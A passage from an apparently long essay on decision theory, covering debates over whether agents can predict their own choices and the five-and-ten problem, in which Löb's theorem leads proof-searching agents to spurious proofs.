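- Buy the ticket and do B, for 8 − P.
- Do B without the ticket, for 8.

At any price below 4 the first option is best, and even at 4 it costs her nothing compared with doing A alone. Her fair price is therefore 4, and her betting rate is 4/4 = 1. If betting rates are credences, she is already certain that she will do A. Levi also holds the weak thesis, on which an act that she is certain not to do is not an option for her, so B is not an option. The same reasoning removes every inferior act from every decision, so the instruction to choose the best act never rules anything out. Levi would rather give up the credences than accept this result.

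Spohn also argued that a decision maker picks the act she likes most, regardless of how probable it is. Since the probabilities of her acts play no role in the choice, he saw no point in ascribing them to her.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi allows that an agent can have credences about her present options without contradicting herself. But he holds that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and that she should not use them to calculate the value of her options. His thesis is therefore a rule for good deliberation and does not limit what an agent is able to work out.

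### Replies on behalf of prediction

Rabinowicz noticed that Spohn's argument needs an extra premise. The ticket that costs 97 is worth buying only if the buyer is certain that she will then do B. She can buy it without deciding to do B, and if she then does A, she loses 97. She could be certain if she knew that she always acts rationally. But an agent who knows that, and can work out which act is rational, already knows what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

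A weaker version of the argument still holds. Offering the agent a bet on B may make her more likely to do B, so we can't infer her credence before the offer from her response to it. Rabinowicz accepts this but sees it as a problem with using bets to measure credences. He concludes that some credences exist even though they don't show up as betting rates.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the interference. The agent agrees to a price and a payout without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Owning the ticket would give her a reason to do B, and having sold it would give her a reason not to, so if she has no idea which it will be, she gains no motive either way. If she judges the deal by its worst case, she accepts only when the price divided by the payout equals her credence. He admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant, so the arrangement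 could show that the credence has a meaning but would rarely reveal what the credence is.

Rabinowicz argues against Levi that an agent can be willing to take a bet together with an act without being willing to take the bet by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, for example, may be ready to swerve and accelerate at once, but not ready to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that such doubts have no place in the example. He says that if taking the bet and doing the act is an option for the agent, she must believe that choosing it would bring it about. If she can't count on that, she is predicting her behaviour and no longer deliberating about it.

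This reply protects the calculation, but only by treating the bet and the act as a single choice. The price she would pay as part of that choice is little evidence of what she believed before making it, so Rabinowicz has the stronger argument on this point. Levi's remaining objection is that the credences are useless, but Rabinowicz suggests two uses for them. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. Credences can also explain why some deliberations never settle. In the example "Death in Damascus", a man believes that Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. Eventually he leans towards the other city, and the process reverses.

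The decision theorist James Joyce also rejects the strong thesis. He counts an intention as a kind of self-justifying belief about one's own action, so a half-formed intention is a credence. But he also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a fallacy. Liu and Price (2019) examine his reasons in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* and conclude that he and Levi agree about how to deliberate and differ mainly over whether to call an intention a belief.

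Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, makes the most general attack. If the strong thesis were true, gaps in an agent's credences would open every time she deliberated rationally, and he argues that such gaps threaten the foundations of probability theory. Three of his objections are easy to state:

- The agent's credence about her choice vanishes when she starts to deliberate and returns when she stops. Neither change follows the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence.
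- The gap spreads. If a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no credence that she will worry.
- Onlookers may assign probabilities to her choice while she may not, although she usually has better evidence than they do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. Their example is a detective who is 75% confident at noon that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. At three o'clock, it would be misleading to report her as 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. On their account, deliberation is another way of updating.

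That answers the first two objections better than the third, because the detective's gap comes only from the time it takes to think. For the third, they borrow an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. When a person asks herself whether she believes that it is raining, she looks at the weather, not at her own mind. Likewise, when she asks what she is going to do now, she considers what to do. If a landlady asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today, the second question only repeats the first while he is still deciding. He can know what he will choose, but he learns it by choosing.

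Liu and Price allow that the guest's phone could predict his order while he dithers. They think it is partly a matter of words whether the guest and his phone together count as one agent. The same issue arises for a program, since one routine can predict while another deliberates. Moran's point depends on the agent's responsibility for its decision, and it does not rule out the predicting routine finding a proof of what the program will do. There remains the question of how the deliberating routine would respond to that proof if it could read it.

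### From credence to proof

A proof is stronger than a credence of 70%. An agent that trusts its proof system and proves that it returns 1 is certain that it will not return 2. The weak thesis, which has many more supporters than the strong one, rules out such certainty during deliberation. In Levi's version, a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, and a proof of one action excludes the others. Rabinowicz defends credences between 0 and 1, but his examples do not show that an agent can deliberate about an action it has proved it will take.

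The dispute supports designing the agent to evaluate its possible acts without predicting which one it will choose. Rabinowicz points out that a decision theory can use the probability of each consequence given an act without assigning a probability to the act itself. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, Slepnev's agent uses proofs of what follows from each act, without a proof of which act it will take.

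Probabilities can let the missing figure back in, however. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem believes that whichever choice she makes, the predictor has foreseen it with probability 0.99. Suppose she also believes that whichever prediction the predictor has made, she will fulfil it with probability 0.99. Let p be her credence that she takes one box, and q her credence that the predictor foresaw one box. Then

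*p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)*

*q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)*

and the only solution is p = q = 0.5. She has a credence about her own choice without having considered her inclinations at all. Levi concludes that a problem described in this way is not a proper decision problem. With proofs the leak is more direct: an agent that proves what the predictor foresaw, and proves that the predictor is right, has proved its own action.

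*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026, draft) is about certainty. It looks at what Hieronymi calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose a woman completely trusts her best friend's judgement, and the friend is sure that the woman will adopt a particular child. The woman has not decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. Her confidence in the prediction doesn't hinder her as she works through the decision and, if anything, grows as she does so.

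In a stranger example, a man pays neuroscientists, who have put a chip in his brain, to make sure he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. At seven he looks at the weather and decides to stay on the couch, though he remains certain he will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he might as well go, and goes.

Hieronymi argues that philosophers have confused an outcome's being certain with its being out of one's control. If someone has a 30% chance of a fatal illness and nothing she does will affect it, the outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide. In other cases, the outcome depends on a person's decision, and she is certain of it because she is sure how she will decide.

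On this account, a prediction never replaces a decision. The man on the couch knows he will go for a walk, but he stays there until he decides to go. This contradicts the claim that fully predicting one's own choice is the same as making it, at least when the prediction isn't based on the person's own reasons for acting. Ismael's oracle is different because nothing settles the answer until the oracle gives it.

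FairBot meets Hieronymi's condition, since it can be certain that it will cooperate with its copy and its cooperation still depends on its own search. But her happy cases leave out predictions that a person would rather not fulfil. A man who knows that he always puts off writing reviews may predict that he won't write this one, and Hieronymi thinks he does best to plan around his weakness, for example by declining the invitation. He may also write the review after all, because evidence about his character can mislead. A proof in a sound system cannot be wrong, so if a program's code makes it reject a bad action whenever it proves that it will take that action, its search never finds such a proof, by the same argument as for AntiBot. A program can find the proof only if its code lets it take the action after finding it.

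## The view that proving one's own action spoils the decision

FairBot can safely prove that it will cooperate with its copy, because its designer wanted it to cooperate. Such a proof is more dangerous for an agent that is supposed to find the best of several options. The danger came up in a short exchange on LessWrong in 2009.

Tim Tyler saw nothing puzzling in an agent that considers actions it will not take. He wrote that the agent doesn't know which action it will take, and that if it did, it would take that action and stop calculating the consequences of the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the agent needs to be uncertain about which action is best, not about which one it will take. If an agent does whatever it knows it will do, he argued, anyone can get it to do anything, even shoot itself, by telling it that it will.

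Tyler answered that agents need not believe what they hear. He thought a sensible agent treats another agent's forecast of its behaviour as an attempt to manipulate it, unless the forecaster is knowledgeable and trustworthy. A third participant compared an agent that acts on its own forecasts to a calculator that answers 2 + 2 with "whatever I output for 2 + 2". Any output would be correct by that standard, so a calculator designed to meet it would not necessarily output 4.

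Tyler's defence works against hearsay, but an agent has no such reason to distrust a valid proof in its own system, and it can find one without anyone's help. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, gives an example in which an agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Let K be "the agent kills itself". The rule makes □K → K provable, so by Löb's theorem K is provable too. The agent finds the proof itself and acts on it.

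Hardly anyone would write that rule on purpose. But Tyler's remark suggests a rule that a designer might well write: to save effort, the agent doesn't evaluate any option it has proved it won't take.

### How an agent can lose a good option

Suppose an agent must return 5 or 10 and receives that many dollars. Let R be the statement "the agent does not return 10". The agent first searches for a proof of R. If it finds one, it rules out 10 and returns 5. Otherwise it works out what each option pays and returns the better one.

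The rule looks harmless. In a sound system R has a proof only if the agent really won't return 10, and then any time spent on evaluating the 10 would be wasted. Löb's theorem shows what goes wrong:

1. Suppose R has a proof. The search finds it, and the agent crosses off the 10 and returns 5. So R is true. PA can follow this reasoning from the agent's code, which gives ⊢ □R → R.
2. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ R.
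3. The proof therefore exists. The search finds it, and the agent crosses off the 10.

None of these steps depends on how much the second option pays. The agent would reject it even if it paid ten million dollars, because the part of the program that compares payoffs never runs. An agent with a limited search makes the same mistake if the limit is large enough, for the reasons that apply to FairBot.

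The argument seems to prove too much, since it would apply to the 5 as well. Let S be "the agent does not return 5", and suppose the agent crossed off every option it proved it wouldn't take. Then PA would prove both R and S. But PA can also prove from the code that the agent returns one of the two numbers, so PA would be inconsistent.

The argument is mistaken because an agent cannot follow the rule for every option. It has to return something, so once it has crossed off one number it must return the other, whatever else it proves. Step 1 is therefore available for R only if PA can show that a proof of R would be found before a proof of S. The agent loses whichever number it checks first, so it gets the 10 only if its code happens to check the 5 first.

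### The five-and-ten problem

A designer who knew this argument would leave out the crossing-off rule and let the agent compare payoffs. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that does nothing except compare payoffs still ends up with 5 dollars. Demski and Garrabrant give a version with two short programs:

```
def agent():
    search, up to some limit, for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "(agent() = 5  → universe() = x) and
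         (agent() = 10 → universe() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds such a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10

def universe():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5
```

The agent takes the 10 dollars by default and switches to the 5 only if it finds a proof that the 5 pays more. If the search limit is high enough, the agent always returns 5. This is surprising because `universe()` returns whatever amount the agent picks, so one would expect the search to find no such proof.

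Let P be the sentence "if `agent()` returns 5, `universe()` returns 5; and if `agent()` returns 10, `universe()` returns 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof within the limit. P has the required form, with x = 5 and y = 0. The search will find this proof, unless it first finds another in which x is greater than y. Either way the agent returns 5.
2. If the agent returns 5, the first half of P is true, because `universe()` then returns 5.
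3. The second half of P is true as well, because its condition, "`agent()` returns 10", is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, which gives ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. The search finds a proof, and the agent takes the 5 dollars.

The agent has made no logical mistake, since P is true, its proof is valid, and PA is sound. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the low value it gives the 10 dollars holds only if the agent takes the 5. They add that the error is stable, meaning the agent can't correct it by learning more or thinking longer. Longer thought causes the error, since an agent that stopped after checking a few short proofs would find nothing and take the 10 by default.

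### Why a rejected option can have any payoff

Two faults combine in this result. The first, shared with the crossing-off rule, is that proving the agent will reject an option causes the agent to reject it. The second is how the agent interprets "if". It wants to know what would happen if it took the 10 dollars, but it relies on a conditional that is true for any payoff when the agent doesn't take the 10. The zero in P doesn't come from `universe()`, whose first line pays 10 dollars if the agent takes the 10. The argument for the second half of P never uses that line.

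The second fault makes the first possible, even though no line of the agent's code tells it to drop an option that it has proved it won't take. A proof that the agent returns 5 can be extended in a few lines to prove that the 10 is worthless, and the agent returns 5 because of that proof. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* therefore reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which has the same form as the rule about the coffee.

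People do not seem to have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that he will take the 10 dollars and asks himself what would happen if he took the 5. He may come up with an absurd answer, such as that he would have to be blind. This doesn't harm his choice, because the absurd answer is about the worse option and he still takes the 10. The formal agent has an equally absurd belief about the better option, so it never takes the 10.

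An agent that is uncertain about its own action doesn't have to reason about an impossibility, but its expectations could still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It believes that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it to the right. The damage would make it insane and have many other bad consequences, so it expects going right to turn out badly. If that expectation is the reason it always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong, even though it never gave going right a probability of zero.

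A simpler cure would be to put each action directly into the universe program: replace `agent()` by 10, run `universe()` and see what comes out. Readers of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* suggested this to Slepnev, and in the five-and-ten problem it works. It stops working when the universe contains the agent's decision in a second place under another name. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may run a differently written program that provably returns the same number as `agent()`. Replacing only the visible call leaves the prediction as it was, whereas a proof that starts from "if `agent()` returns 1" can carry the assumption over to the predictor. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives this as the reason for studying agents that reason with such conditionals, since they can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. (UDT stands for updateless decision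 theory, which tells an agent to do what would have seemed wisest before it learned anything about its situation.)

### Why Slepnev's first agent escapes

Slepnev's 2010 agent uses the same faulty reading of "if", yet it takes the 10 dollars because it finishes its search before choosing. It goes through every proof up to its limit, records every payoff it can prove for each action, and returns the action with the highest payoff.

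Suppose this agent found a proof of R, the statement that it does not return 10, and that the proof was short enough for a few more lines to fit within the limit.

1. If the system is sound, R is true, so the agent returns 5.
2. Any payoff that the agent proved for returning 5 must then be the real one, 5 dollars, because the "if" part is true and a sound system proves nothing false.
3. From R, a few more lines prove "if `agent()` returns 10, `universe()` returns 1,000,000". The search covers those lines too, so a million goes on the list for the 10.
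4. A million is more than 5, so the agent returns 10, which contradicts step 1.

So there is no early proof of R. The same argument, with the two numbers exchanged, rules out an early proof that the agent won't return 5. A proof that the agent returns one number becomes a proof that it doesn't return the other with the addition of a line or two, so the agent cannot learn early what it will do. PA proves that the agent returns 10, but only by a proof too long to leave room for those extra lines.

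Slepnev's post makes the point with a joke. If the agent derived a contradiction from an action it was not going to take, it would conclude that the action could bring it any payoff. It would then take the action, showing that arithmetic is inconsistent.

A reader of the post also inferred that the agent can't prove two different payoffs for the same action. Suppose it had proved both that returning 10 brings 10 and that returning 10 brings nothing. Together these refute "`agent()` returns 10", so the million would follow as before. Once the agent has proved the true payoff from the code of the universe, it therefore can't also prove a spurious one. If the universe is so complicated that the proof of the true payoff exceeds the limit, the agent may still do badly, but only because it has found no proof in favour of the better action.

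The protection therefore depends on the agent using the highest payoff it can prove for each action, as well as on its search being complete. An agent that used the lowest payoff it could prove would have no reason to pursue the imaginary million, and the argument would not rule out its proving that it rejects the 10.

Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who later worked on these problems at MIRI, pointed out in the comments that the argument guarantees only that the agent receives the payoff it proved for the action it takes. It does not show that the payoffs listed for the other actions are right in any ordinary sense, and Fallenstein doubted that such a claim had a clear meaning outside the algorithm. This makes no difference for the 2010 agent, but it matters if a module that assigns probabilities to statements replaces the search for proofs and the agent maximises its expected payoff.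 Suppose action 1 would yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5. An "evil" module could assign 99% to "action 1 brings 1" and 99% to "action 2 brings 5". The agent would then take action 2 and get 5. Both statements would be true, the first because the agent never took action 1, and a reply in the same thread noted that the module could therefore be both entirely truthful and evil. Scoring the module on how much probability it gives to false statements would not reveal the problem.

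### A valid proof that misleads

Fallenstein's example uses probabilities, and two other participants, one of them Nesov, asked for a formal version. Slepnev supplied one in 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem itself.

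The obvious way of writing this down fails. The proof would have to talk about what the agent does on receiving that very proof, so it would have to contain its own text and more besides. Slepnev therefore added a third program that produces the proof, so that the proof can refer to itself by naming the program. With clearer names, the three come to this:

```
def world():
    if agent(finder()) == 1: return 5
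    return 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "agent(finder()) = a → world() = u, and
         agent(finder()) ≠ a → world() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise, solve the problem independently

def finder():
    go through all proofs until one proves X, and return it
```

The world returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else. X is the sentence "if `agent(finder())` is 1, the world returns 5, and if it is not 1, the world returns at most 5". Quining allows X and `finder` to refer to each other.

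Suppose X has a proof. Then `finder` returns it, the agent verifies it and returns 1, and the world returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ X. So `finder` finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Tyler replied to Yudkowsky that agents needn't believe what people tell them. Slepnev's agent believes only what it has checked, but whoever supplies the proof can still steer it. Slepnev concludes that such an agent can't use just any proof searcher, even one that is certain to return only valid arguments, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions.

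The supplier need not be malicious. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that the other action is better has to work through that calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as long as before, because it can skip the calculation and rely on the agent never taking that branch. A designer might reasonably have the searcher begin with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0, action 1 would be the right choice, and the agent might take it because of the spurious proof, in which case the good result would not be evidence of good reasoning.

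The 2010 and 2012 agents use the same logic. The 2010 agent considers all the proofs that fit within its limit and takes the action with the highest proven utility, whereas the 2012 agent acts on a single valid proof.

### Whether "provable" means "found first"

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects to the step "if P is provable, the agent returns 5" in the usual derivation. According to the post, this step confuses the existence of a proof of P somewhere in the system with the agent's search reaching such a proof before anything that makes the agent do something else. The agent's behaviour depends on what its search reaches first.

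The post considers two kinds of agent. The first looks for any proof that one option pays more than the other, and acts on the first it finds. A proof of P doesn't determine what this agent does, because the agent might find a proof that the 10 pays more first. To complete the step, it would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier. The obvious way is to prove that no provable statement has a shorter disproof, but according to the post, the agent can't prove this. The second kind of agent looks only for a proof of P. The step is then correct, but the agent can never return 10. It either takes the 5 or searches forever, which is unsurprising given how it is built.

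Slepnev had run into the same difficulty in 2010. A reader of his post proposed an agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates once it proves one payoff for cooperating and a lower one for defecting. Slepnev replied that Löb's theorem seems to need searches that do not stop early. If Bob may stop early, Alice has to prove that Bob will find a certain proof before he stops, because the proof's existence is no longer enough.

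The objection fails as a criticism of Demski and Garrabrant's derivation, because their agent belongs to neither of the two kinds. The only proof that stops its search is a proof that the 5 pays more. A proof that the 10 pays more doesn't end the search or change the outcome, so the order in which the agent finds the two proofs doesn't matter, and the disputed step is sound. The agent can also return 10, since it does so whenever it finds no proof that the 5 pays more.

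This criticism works better against what people infer from the derivation. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since the agent takes the 5 only because they made 5 the response to a proof and 10 the default. They then consider an even-handed agent, which looks for any proof of what the two actions yield and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 dollars, because it can prove in a few lines from the code of `universe()` that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10.

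Demski and Garrabrant do not think this solves the problem, for the reason Slepnev gave in 2012. As the universe gets harder to predict, the natural proofs get longer and the spurious ones hardly do, so eventually the shortest proof is spurious. But the earlier objection applies here too, because for an even-handed agent, a spurious proof built on Löb's theorem has to establish that no proof in favour of the 10 turns up earlier in the search. Checking all the earlier proofs one at a time would make it enormously long. Demski and Garrabrant do not explain how a short proof would manage this, so the danger is plausible for even-handed agents, but they have not demonstrated it.

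One commenter on the forum post argued instead that the core of the five-and-ten problem isn't specific to any algorithm. In the commenter's view, the problem is to make sense of what the agent could be thinking in the world where it takes the 5, and of what the agent in the other world should conclude from that. The commenter also conceded that the breakdown isn't inevitable and that one usually has to alter an algorithm to produce it. The post's author answered, fairly, that the question had been about the step that uses Löb's theorem, which the reply had not addressed.

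### When the agent knows its own search order

Benson-Tilsen works out a case in which an even-handed agent knows enough about its search. The usual derivation has two steps that infer "the agent finds it" from "there is a proof", and Benson-Tilsen observes that these steps can't be valid for every agent. If they were, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The steps require information about the order of the search.

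Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. No program could do this for all statements, but the oracle ensures that the agent never misses a proof that exists. For each action, the agent has a list of possible payoffs. It goes down the list, queries the oracle on whether PA proves that the action brings each payoff, and records the first payoff for which PA does. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

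For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the payoff at the top of that action's list. PA proves the true payoff, because the universe is simple enough for that by the model's assumption. If the agent recorded a different payoff, PA would prove two payoffs for the same action, and so would prove that the agent doesn't take it. PA would then prove every payoff for that action, so the answer to the first question would already have been yes.

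The outcome now depends on the first entry in each list. Suppose the list for the 5 dollars begins with 5 and the list for the 10 dollars begins with 0. As before, R is the statement "the agent does not return 10".

1. Suppose PA proves R. Then it proves that returning 10 brings 0, which is the first thing the agent asks about the 10. It records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and returns 5. So R is true.
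2. PA can follow this, so ⊢ □R → R, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ R. The agent returns 5.

This agent has no default and no bias in its final comparison, yet it still rejects the better option. The search-order objection doesn't help here, because PA can prove from the code which question comes first.

If the list for the 10 starts with a million, a proof of R in PA would make the agent record a million for the 10 and take it, so R would be false. Since PA is sound, it doesn't prove R, and the agent works down the list to the true payoff of 10 dollars and takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent of this kind is certain to get the best available payoff, whatever the actions really pay, only if every list begins with the highest possible payoff. This ordering works much like the diagonal rule, which has the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Slepnev's 2010 agent gets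 a similar benefit without an oracle, because it completes its search and keeps the highest payoff it finds, so an absurdly high payoff overrides a spuriously low one.

### Which designs are at risk

What the agent tries to prove matters as much as the order in which it searches. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a technical note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, compares three kinds of agent. A maximiser compares the payoffs of all its actions and takes the best. A satisficer takes any action it can prove good enough. A "meliorizer" has a fallback action and takes a different one only if it can prove that one better.

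The satisficer is safe because its choice doesn't depend on what an action it doesn't take would have brought, so conditionals with false "if" parts don't influence it. Suppose its standard is a payoff of at least 7 dollars. To take the 5, it would need a proof that if it returns 5, it gets at least 7. It would then return 5 and get only 5 dollars, so its system would have proved something false. However, the satisficer may pass over a better option. With a standard of 3 dollars, it could stop at the 5.

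Fallenstein counts Slepnev's maximiser among the vulnerable designs, but describes it as proving one payoff for each action and then comparing the payoffs. That description fits an agent that stops searching for proofs about an action once it has proved a payoff for it. Slepnev's 2010 agent keeps searching, and the argument from soundness depends on this.

| Design | Rule | Choice in the five-and-ten problem |
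|---|---|---|
| Maximiser with a complete search | Take the action with the highest payoff found anywhere in the search | 10 |
| Maximiser that keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action | Take the action with the higher recorded payoff | 5 or 10, depending on the order of its questions |
| Agent that acts on the first comparison it proves | Take whichever action that proof favours | 10 if the universe is simple and short proofs come first |
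| Meliorizer with the 10 as its fallback | Take the 5 on a proof that it pays more | 5 |
| Satisficer with a standard of 7 dollars | Take any action that provably brings at least 7 | 10 |

The choices in the table assume that the search is long enough to find the proofs that matter.

Fallenstein uses the meliorizer to argue that the five-and-ten problem doesn't vanish for realistic agents, which can seldom find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. A meliorizer keeps to a tolerable plan until it can prove that another plan is better, and the obvious way to build one leaves it open to the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is built this way, with taking the 10 dollars as its tolerable plan, and it takes the 5 dollars instead.

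## Whether unknown future inputs rule such proofs out

Slepnev's `agent()` takes no input, so its code alone determines its action. An agent that acts in the world also has sensors, and its action depends on their readings. Its source code does not contain future readings, so the code alone does not determine what the agent will do. Someone may therefore object that such an agent cannot prove its action from its code, however well it reasons.

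Suppose the same program returns 1 in one possible world and 2 in another because its sensors report different things. A proof that uses only facts about the code applies equally in both worlds. If it concluded that the program returns 1, it would be wrong in the second world, so no such proof exists in a sound system. This limit is stricter than the ones that apply to an agent without input, where a proof of the action exists but may be too long for the agent to find. With unknown inputs, a longer search would not help, and it makes no difference how the agent would respond to the proof.

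The argument is correct, but it applies only to statements that name an action without mentioning the input, and only when the action varies with the input.

### A program with three inputs

Take an agent that sees a traffic light, which is red, amber or green, and either stops or goes:

```
def agent(light):
    if light == "green":
        return GO
    return STOP
```

The phrase "`agent(light)` returns GO" is neither true nor false until `light` has a specific value or the claim covers every value. The program `agent("red")` has no unknown inputs, and PA proves what it returns. PA can often prove a claim about every value too, by dividing the inputs into cases.

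| Statement about the agent | What a proof needs |
|---|---|
| If the light is red, it stops | The code |
| If the light is amber, it stops | The code |
| If the light is green, it goes | The code |
| It never goes unless the light is green | The code |
| It does the same on red as on amber | The code |
| It will stop | The code, and the fact that the light is not green |
| It will go | The code, and the fact that the light is green |

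Even the last two rows require less than a full report of the input in one case, because an agent that knows only that the light isn't green can prove that it will stop. If the programmer deletes the two lines about green, the agent stops on every input and can prove "I never go" before it receives any input. Like the original program, the under-water program has one simple condition and a provable response to it.

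### Inputs that arrive one after another

A plan may call for many observations, and the agent may not know how many. Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, examine what an agent can know about such a plan before it starts. Their example is an agent that wants to cut down a tree. It can chop, and it can look to find out whether the tree is down. The tree needs some whole number of chops, but the agent doesn't know the number and has no upper limit for it. Its plan is a loop:

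```
while the tree is not down:
    chop
    look
```

Before the first chop, the agent can prove that it will stop and that the tree will then be down. Every tree it might face needs some finite number of chops, n. The tree falls on the nth pass through the loop, and the agent stops when it next looks and sees that the tree is down. It cannot prove in advance how many chops it will make, or even that a million will be enough.

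A natural way of checking plans in advance wrongly rejects the plan in this example. The planner goes through the plan step by step, confirming each time that the agent will know its next action and can reach the end of the plan after any observation consistent with what it has seen so far. However many times the agent has chopped, the tree could still be standing, as far as the agent knows. The planner must therefore allow for a run in which the agent chops and looks forever, so it rejects the plan. Every finite part of that run is possible, but no tree that fits the agent's knowledge could produce all of it.

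Sardina and colleagues prove that this step-by-step check accepts a plan only if a loop-free plan, with a length limit known in advance, would do the same job. Their own definition requires the plan to succeed in every possible world, with a single world supplying all the observations from beginning to end. This definition accepts the tree plan and every plan that the step-by-step check accepts.

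To prove what it will do, an agent has to show that its code leads to a certain result in every world it considers possible. It can do this without predicting its observations. The future-inputs objection looks stronger than it is because of the same mistake, assuming that each coming observation could be anything, regardless of the others. Under that assumption, an agent seems unable to know much about its own future. Sardina and colleagues ask only what follows from the agent's knowledge, with no limit on the reasoning required. Their result therefore does not guarantee that an agent with a deadline would find the proof, although the proof for the tree is a few lines long.

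### Choosing a policy

Unknown future inputs don't logically rule out conditional proofs, but such proofs may not be about the agent's decision. The agent decides to stop when the light turns red, and "if the light is red, I stop" seems to describe that later event.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes decisions in a way that weakens this doubt. An agent has its source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S inside it. To compare outputs, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y when given X. Every part of the universe that runs S on X would then receive Y.

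Some parts may run S on an input that the agent never receives. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with 100 dollars, paying on heads leaves it with nothing after heads and 10,100 after tails, an average of 5,050, while refusing leaves it with 100 either way. After tails, the agent never sees the input "heads", but whether it receives the 10,000 dollars depends on what S returns for that input.

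In a forum discussion of Slepnev's model, one participant insisted that an agent chooses differently when it observes different things. Vladimir Nesov answered that one can see the agent as making a single choice, without regard to any observation. It chooses a policy, which is a small program that turns observations into actions.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the difference between two versions of Dai's theory. In the first, the agent waits for X and then picks the Y with the highest expected utility. In the second, called UDT1.1, it begins with a calculation that uses no input at all. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, it computes

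*EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)*

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the programs the agent cares about. U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The agent chooses the mapping f* with the highest total and returns f*(X) when X arrives. With three lights and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 mappings to compare. In the discussion under his post, Dai described the ideal S as a giant lookup table with an entry for every input it might receive.

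The second version also lets an agent prove things that it can't prove with the first. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons, and an experimenter tells each copy which button to press. If both obey, they win 500 dollars; if only one obeys, they win 100; otherwise they get nothing. A copy told to press button 1 can't easily prove "if I press 1 when told to press 1, we win 500", because the other copy may have been told to press 2, and the payoff then depends on how the program responds to that instruction. But the statement "if our policy is to obey, we win 500" follows directly from the rules.

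### The old problem in the new choice

An agent that chooses a policy first can be written like this:

```
def agent(light):
    policy = choose_policy()
    return policy[light]
```

`choose_policy()` again takes no arguments. If it halts, PA proves which policy it returns, so all the difficulties of an agent that can prove its own action also apply to the choice of a policy.

The five-and-ten problem carries over almost unchanged. Suppose the agent sees the light and then takes 5 or 10 dollars, and `choose_policy()` picks "always take 10" unless it finds a proof, within a generous limit, that "always take 5" pays more. Let P be the statement "for every light, the universe pays 5 if the policy is 'always take 5', and pays 0 if the policy is 'always take 10'".

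The argument from Löb's theorem then applies as before. A proof of P within the limit would make the agent choose "always take 5", which would make P true under every light. So P is provable, and the agent takes 5 dollars under every light.

The proof doesn't depend on the colour of the light, which remains unknown throughout. Unknown inputs therefore don't protect an agent from spurious proofs. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that if an agent is only 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem, the usual trouble can still arise within that 95%.

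### Where the objection keeps its force

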